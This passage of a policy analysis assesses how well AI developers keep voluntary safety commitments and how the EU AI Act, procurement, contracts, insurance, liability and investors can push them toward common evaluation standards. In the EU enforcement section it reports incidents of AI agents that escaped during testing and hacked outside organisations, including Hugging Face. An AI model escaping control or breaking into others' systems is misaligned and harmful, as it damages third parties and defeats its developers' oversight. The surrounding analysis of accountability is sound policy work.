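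These scores measure only the practices that companies disclosed. A zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but published no evidence. The companies had promised public reporting but had not otherwise agreed to publish such evidence, and they have a fair reason to keep some security details private.

Some points were also easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step regardless of what else the company was doing. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The average score of 53% may therefore be too generous in some ways and too harsh in others, and it does not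 mean that companies broke 47% of their promises.

### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks they produced

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model approached them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Signatories agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations where appropriate, and to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks.

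Anyone can check whether a company has kept the most basic promise, which is to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 signatories had done so and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung also signed in Seoul but appear in neither group. Two-thirds of the 18 companies accounted for had therefore kept the promise, though xAI had published only a draft by the deadline.

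It is harder to judge whether the frameworks promise much. Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the 12 texts on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for firm promises than for phrases such as "may consider".

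Of the 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because most frameworks used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most had no process for finding kinds of risk they had not already listed.

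Scores are low partly because companies are being compared with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules. But a company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The drafters of a common evaluation standard could therefore combine promises that at least one company has already made into a much stronger text than most companies have now, without waiting for new research or a shared fund to pay for it.

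The scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do. A company could earn high marks for clear danger thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model. Considering companies' actions as well can change their rank. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's text was more explicit about how AI could cause a catastrophe. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third, so that result warrants some caution.

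METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares companies' safety frameworks by subject without grading them. The subjects include how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities, how often they should test, and what would make the company halt development. The comparison covers what companies promised rather than what they did. It is less useful than grades for ranking companies, but probably more useful to someone drafting a shared standard, who needs to know where the frameworks already agree.

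### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, while the headline of Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) gives a grander description. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

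- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Since the company decides what it intends, an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as planned. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies agreed instead to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices.

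The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some when they met members of the government's AI task force on 3 December 2026 (CNA, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it will implement its controls, including those meant to stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for these controls. They made a weaker promise to "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

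These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. In January, anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The quality of the audits will be harder to check, because none of the announced milestones requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to promising comparable results. Participants agreed to it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Nine governments also signed, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan.

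Early press reports listed slightly different signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted ten companies, including Sakana AI of Japan, and six countries. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed. According to BetaKit, the declaration remained open to new signatories, so they may still sign.

The promise most relevant to a common standard is to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standardised format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a shared public repository. The signatories also agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with common technical standards. They did not say who would run the repository, and they set no deadline for any of this, so there is no date after which an outsider could say that a signatory had failed.

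The promise on outside evaluation is weaker still. Developers agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with existing practices and arrangements, so a developer could keep the promise without changing anything it does. A separate passage commits signatories to strict compliance with safety standards and to independent evaluation, but it covers only standards that a national authority has established or recognised, so it does not yet require anything in countries without them.

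The French safety group CeSIA told reporters that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc adds that it sets no shared limits on risk. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the legal scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau says he has nothing against the text but does not expect it to work unless regulators follow up. That criticism seems right about outside evaluation but less persuasive about the common format, which companies could adopt without a regulator if somebody wrote it and set a date for adopting it. STREAM, a free reporting standard, already covers chemical and biological tests.

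### Broader indexes of safety and transparency

Two recurring indexes grade companies without tying the grades to any one set of promises. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers both promises and practice, including published frameworks, test results and safety research. In the December 2025 edition, the highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies, xAI, Zhipu AI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got grades in the D range. Meta has since risen in the rankings and xAI has fallen.

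*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they built their flagship model, what it can do and how people use it. The 13 companies averaged about 41 points, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed both the questions and the sample. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

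A company can score well on the index without being safe, because the index measures transparency, much of it about subjects such as training data. IBM's 95 points give very little indication of whether anyone could misuse its models. But the fall in the average points to a risk for any common standard that relies on voluntary reporting, because companies that published something last year may stop.

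### Late safety reports and weaker frameworks

Individual lapses show more about how promises fail than the average scores do. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the March release was experimental and it would publish a card when the model became generally available. On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a system card.

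Both explanations have some basis. GPT-4.1 was weaker than OpenAI's best reasoning models, and Google did publish a card before the full launch. But the public could already use the experimental Gemini, so people were exposed to any danger it posed before that launch. In the 2023 commitments, companies promised reports on "significant" new releases but were left to decide for themselves which releases were significant, so both OpenAI and Google could claim to have kept their word.

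xAI's lapses were clearer. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but the final version did not appear until August. In July, it released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card in August.

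Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. xAI published the final framework the month after it released Grok 4, without those thresholds. The timing is troubling, though it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

Other companies have also weakened their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would need to meet so that it no longer covered theft by some of the company's more sophisticated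 insiders.

The most important revision came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework removed a pledge made in the first version, from September 2023. Anthropic had committed to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the new text would not require a pause if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It promised instead to report regularly on the risks of its models and publish plans for improving safety.

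Anthropic made this change openly and before the old rule had required it to pause, so it revised its promise without breaking it. Its argument about competitors is reasonable. But it removed the promise to pause for cases where competitors are close behind, which is when the promise matters most because a company is most tempted to continue. The 34% that Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic applies to the earlier framework and may no longer be accurate.

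A developer that pauses alone could lose its place in the market, whereas producing a full system card takes some staff time. A pledge to pause unilaterally is therefore much harder to keep than a pledge to report. This favors a narrow evaluation standard, which mostly involves testing and reporting. It also suggests that voluntary promises about what a company must do after a bad result will weaken first.

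### Companies that paid and companies that did not

Paying into the AI Safety Fund did not prevent the lapses at three of its four founders. The founders still do better than other companies in some of the studies. On the White House commitments, their average score is

(83.3% + 80.0% + 76.7% + 73.3%)/4 ≈ 78%,

compared with 45% for the 12 other signatories. The table gives the same comparison for two other measures, with the number of companies in brackets.

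| Study | What it measures | Founders of the fund | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Disclosed practice, to the end of 2024 | 78% (4) | 45% (12) |
| Stelling and colleagues | Written promises | 26% (4) | 16% (8) |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosure about the flagship model | 41 points (3) | 41 points (10) |

The fund's founders took the top four places in the White House study. If the ranking were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,820, so the result is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But it doesn't show that paying into the fund made the companies behave better.

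Size and resources explain part of the gap. The founders are leading developers with staff who can write long safety documents, while the other 12 signatories include companies such as Palantir and Salesforce, for which some of the promises made little sense. Amazon and Meta are a fairer comparison because they are rich and build advanced models. Each scored 66.7%, which narrows the gap from 33 points to about 12. However, both joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, and even this comparison is doubtful if they later contributed to the fund, which is unclear from its original announcement.

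The founders had also shown an interest in safety before they paid into the fund. All four signed the White House commitments in July 2023, three months before they announced the fund, and Anthropic published its first framework before that announcement too. Wang and colleagues found that the July group of companies scored 69% on average and the September group 45%. They suspect that the July companies' existing practices were closer to what the White House asked for. If so, the same interest in safety led companies both to pay into the fund and to score well.

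The scoring itself also accounts for part of the association. Companies earned one of the 30 points for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and most that earned it did so through the Frontier Model Forum, which the fund's founders had set up. That point favours the founders, but it can explain only about three percentage points of the gap.

A better test would compare how companies changed after they paid with how similar companies that never paid changed over the same period. The four founders all committed money at the same time, which leaves too little variation for that test. The fund was also tiny compared with these companies' budgets, and it paid for outside research, so it probably did not change their own system cards much.

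The exceptions better show whether non-contributors can meet a common standard. G42's and Meta's frameworks scored higher than Google's and Microsoft's. On the transparency index, the founders it covered did no better on average than the other companies, and the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, were not founders. These three are not at the frontier and may have fewer secrets to protect. Still, the studies give no reason to expect a developer to fail to adopt a standard merely because it has not paid for it.

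### Which promises companies kept

Developers kept some kinds of promise much more often than others. The table gives six examples from the White House and Seoul commitments, which are not a representative sample. "Kept" means that the researchers found public evidence that the developer did what it promised.

| Promise | Companies that kept it | Fixed date | Named document or action |
|---|---|---|---|
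| Report what the models can do (2023) | 16 of 16 | No | Yes |
| Join a body for sharing safety information (2023) | 16 of 16 | No | Yes |
| Reward outsiders who report faults (2023) | 8 of 16, at least partly | No | Yes |
| Red-team for every listed risk (2023) | 2 of 16 | No | No |
| Empower the teams responsible for trust and safety (2023) | 2 of 16 | No | No |
| Publish a safety framework (2024) | 12 of 18 | Yes | Yes |

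Companies kept promises to publish a named document or take a named action more often than they kept vague ones. This is partly because researchers can find a document more easily than evidence of an empowered team, so the difference in actual conduct may be smaller. Effort and self-interest also matter. Companies like to advertise their models' abilities, and joining a body takes little effort, whereas half the signatories showed no sign of rewarding outsiders for finding faults. Companies can also keep a promise by publishing a document that contains little, as the median framework score of 18% shows.

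The Seoul promise had a firm deadline, and a third of the 18 companies still had no framework well after it. A deadline does not ensure that companies keep a promise, but it makes failure visible. Without one, a company can always say that the work is under way. Outsiders could call xAI's final framework late only because xAI had promised it within three months.

None of the six promises had an outside checker, so the record of AI companies provides almost no evidence about whether one would have helped. Evidence from other industries suggests that outside checkers help, especially the Indian experiment with independently assigned pollution auditors. The auditors due under the White House Accord by 31 December will be the first real test of outside checking in AI on this scale, although the companies will choose them.

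Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, apply only to companies they make sense for, and include a way for the public to verify them. For example, companies could report on each promise six months after making it. Stelling and colleagues' findings suggest also publishing a log of every change to a framework, with reasons, so outsiders can tell a sensible update from a retreat.

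A developer that stays out of a shared fund could follow this advice by promising, in one sentence, to run the common tests on every new model, publish the results in the common format on the day anyone outside the company gets access, and have a named outside evaluator confirm within 30 days that the report is complete. Google's and OpenAI's explanations for their missing cards depended on what counted as a full release or a frontier model. Specifying outside access as the trigger for publication leaves much less room for that argument.

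## Legal duties and commercial pressure on developers that stay outside

A developer that refuses to make voluntary commitments must still obey the law wherever it sells its models. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which binds every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. But the detailed instructions for meeting the Act's safety duties are in a code of practice that companies can decline to sign.

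### The EU code's rules on evaluation

The Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, try to provoke failures, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

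Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, turns the duties into specific steps. A signatory must:

- test a model before release with methods that are at least state of the art, and try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a likely attacker would;
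- give testers enough time, for which the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases;
- give them, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards;
- send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, with all relevant results, the testing and scoring methods, any human baseline, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

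Such a report would fill most of the gaps that graders found in the system cards of spring 2025, but only the AI Office receives it in full. The signatory publishes a summary where necessary, so customers may learn little more than they do now. Each signatory also chooses its own tests and danger thresholds, so the code is more a common procedure than a common evaluation standard.

Qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model, with two exceptions. Under one of them, a signatory can skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code was published. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from minor differences, and nothing else may suggest a materially greater risk. A cheaper version of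 an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship is unlikely to.

The other exception applies when a signatory searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify itself to the AI Office. This exception is easier to abuse because evaluators are scarce and the company makes the first judgement about who is qualified.

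After release, the signatory must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. METR had no such protection when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI signed the code but gave SecureBio only four business days with GPT-6 Astra. That isn't necessarily a breach, because the code gives 20 days only as an example and OpenAI may have given other testers longer.

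### Signing and refusing to sign

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, states that developers that sign the code can show they comply with the EU AI Act by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

A company that hasn't signed the code must demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the code. They also say that non-signatories should expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

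Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

On paper, xAI has accepted the rules on outside evaluators and Meta has not. How much this matters depends on whether the Act itself requires outside evaluation. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says it does for very capable models. But Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing without specifying who must do them, and an explanatory recital refers to "internal or independent external testing". Meta could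 argue that tests by its own staff are enough, and only the EU's courts could settle this.

Whether the two companies signed is also an imperfect guide to their conduct. xAI published its framework late and left out the danger thresholds that were in its draft, while Meta let METR study its internal models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, that is

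$200 billion × 0.03 = $6 billion,

or 2,000 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The Office asked providers about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release in one set, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data in another. The Commission did not name the recipients, but DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* quotes Virkkunen as saying that the safety questions went to all the main AI companies and that all replied.

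The Commission's public statements became sharper as more incidents with escaped agents came to light. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a spokesman's warning on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

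In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relays from that report that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what had changed since. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved.

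Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude agents that escape during internal tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official's reading makes sense as policy, because Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether or not the model was on sale. If the courts reject that reading, the Commission may need developers' cooperation to examine some of their riskiest work.

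In late November the Commission was still gathering information about the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, and to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The Commission already has the legal power to do most of this, but it will need enough skilled staff.

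### Government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy a model until its developer has passed common tests. The United States already does something similar for cloud security through a programme called FedRAMP. A cloud company that wants federal customers normally hires an accredited outside assessor to examine its security. The company pays for its own assessment and doesn't have to contribute to anyone else's.

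Federal contracts can also set conditions on how a model behaves. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to require that the language models they buy follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor has to pay for removing the model. Officials could attach the same penalty to a safety evaluation requirement.

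A large developer could afford to lose federal sales. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, so they were not relying on that income. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a Defense Department demand to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, even though this endangered a contract worth up to $200 million. President Trump then told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company went to court. Anthropic was defending safety restrictions, but another developer could resist a safety test in the same way.

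### Contracts with large customers

Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. A bank or hospital group could go further and make the common tests a condition of buying.

Card payments show how strong such conditions can be. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies set up a council that maintains a shared security standard, and they enforce it through the banks that process merchants' payments. A merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year must document its compliance annually, usually through an outside assessor. Merchants don't have to belong to the council, but few large ones could survive without accepting cards, so they comply.

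No single customer has enough leverage over a frontier developer to make it adopt common standards. A bank that wants the best model has only a few suppliers to choose from, and is usually easier to replace than the developer is. Customers also have little reason to pay for tests of catastrophic risk, because most of the damage would fall on other people.

The law can strengthen customers' position. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to secure rights of access, inspection and audit in contracts for technology that supports critical functions. A developer that wants their business must accept those terms, but the audits mainly check whether the service is secure and reliable, not whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can also complain to the AI Office if they think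 its provider has broken the AI Act, as Mondaq notes, and they can do so regardless of their contract terms.

### Insurance

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the customer first, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer did. In 2025 the company Armilla began selling insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, against losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than they did in an initial assessment. For example, the policy could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

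That works for frequent, measurable errors. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base a premium on, and the losses could exceed what they can pay. They may exclude the risk instead of testing for it. Since January 2026, the standard general liability wording available to US insurers has included optional exclusions for generative AI.

A rich developer can also do without insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle potential claims. Insurance would be hard to ignore only if the law required developers to have it, as it requires drivers to in most countries, and if insurers were willing to sell it.

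### Liability

A person who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and a court could compare the developer's conduct with a common evaluation standard. Ignoring the standard could count against a developer even if its competitors ignored it too. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners hadn't provided radios either, but the court ruled that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

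Lawsuits over AI testing have begun. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging, among other things, that it had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o.

A new EU directive that treats software as a product will help some claimants. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if the company failed to produce relevant evidence that the court had ordered. A developer that could not show how it tested its model would then be in a weak position. The claimant would still normally have to prove that the defect caused the harm.

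The threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. If the developer has only $100 billion to lose, its own expected cost is at most

$100 billion × 0.001 = $100 million a year.

A testing programme that cost $300 million a year and removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but not for the developer. Courts award damages only after harm occurs, so a developer can also gamble that none will.

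### Investors

Investors can attach conditions to their money or put resolutions to a vote. In February 2024 a union federation asked Apple's shareholders to support a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The resolution failed with about 37% of the vote.

A large investor can get more through private negotiation. Under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence. Microsoft's rights to some of OpenAI's technology depended on that claim. An investor could similarly ask for independent verification of safety tests, but it would need to care about the results as much as Microsoft cared about OpenAI's claim.

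Investor pressure often won't lead a developer to adopt common safety tests, because early investors profit from a quick launch and share little of the damage if a model harms outsiders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes and can defeat any shareholder resolution by himself. Investors in a fast-growing private developer may hesitate to demand tests if others are waiting to take their place.

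### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

The publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may have no contract with its users and earn nothing from them, so they can put little commercial pressure on it. The EU's liability directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

The AI Act is stricter. An open licence can excuse a developer from some documentation, but not if the model has systemic risk, as Arab 48 notes. Enforcement is the harder part, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 4 models withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU, but a licence can't stop people from passing copies on. A compulsory evaluation of a downloadable model therefore has to take place before publication, because a later test can warn users but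 can't remove the model from circulation.

The AI Act applies to companies based in China if they offer models in the EU, and Arab 48 reports that some of the AI Office's requests went to Chinese companies. The Commission's list of signatories does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba. A fine will have little effect on a company with few assets or sales in Europe. In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot service in Italy, but people there could still download the model.

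Chinese developers face compulsory tests at home. Under a 2024 technical standard, a public chatbot is expected to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, many of them about political or otherwise prohibited content. This shows that a government can impose numerical tests on its own developers, but the standard's priorities differ from those of STREAM or the EU code. The Chinese government's agreement would probably matter more than any Western customer's demands in getting these developers to adopt shared tests for weapons or loss-of-control risks.

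### Whether a uniform duty favours large companies

Compulsory evaluation costs a small developer a larger share of its revenue. The $5 million testing bill in the earlier hypothetical would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 0.0025% for one that earns $200 billion. The larger company might welcome a rule that its challengers can't afford to follow, which is part of what Aidan Gomez fears.

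Governments can exempt smaller developers from these duties. California and New York combine thresholds for computing power and revenue. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk based on computing power alone, but lets small and medium-sized signatories to its code of practice submit less detailed reports. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note that a threshold can also depend on the number of users, and recommend that governments be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

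Computing power is a poor measure of danger when training methods improve. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and by the number of tokens in its training data. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

a third of the EU threshold, although the model competed with the best American ones of its time. The threshold can also catch too many developers. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. The Commission can adjust in both directions, because the Act lets it designate a less computing-intensive model as risky and lets providers contest the presumption.

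A revenue threshold protects start-ups but is a poor measure of risk, since a company with no sales can build a dangerous model. A better rule would select developers for testing by the capability of their models, with computing power as a first filter, and use revenue to determine who has to pay.

Free public testing would make that possible. The British institute already tests models at public expense, and the Commission's planned environments could do the same for small developers in Europe. The EU code says only that the AI Office "may provide support or resources" to smaller signatories. A firm promise of support would answer the objection much better, although a small developer would still need staff to prepare the model, and public testers could cause delays if they had too few people.

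### How much each lever depends on consent

The table ranks the levers from the least to the most dependent on the developer's consent to common tests. The order is a judgement based on the examples above.

| Lever | What the developer can still refuse |
|---|---|
| Legal duty to evaluate | Very little, unless it leaves the market or is out of the regulator's reach |
| Liability | The tests themselves, if it accepts the risk of being sued later |
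| Government purchasing | The sale |
| Large customers' contracts | The sale, or the particular terms if the customer needs the model |
| Insurance | The policy, if it can cover its own losses |
| Investors' conditions | The money, or the resolution if its founder controls the votes |
| Signing a voluntary code | Everything in the code that the law does not require |

Governments can make several of these forms of pressure depend less on developers' consent. The EU made audit rights compulsory in banks' contracts, and a law requiring developers to carry insurance would make insurers' conditions harder to refuse.
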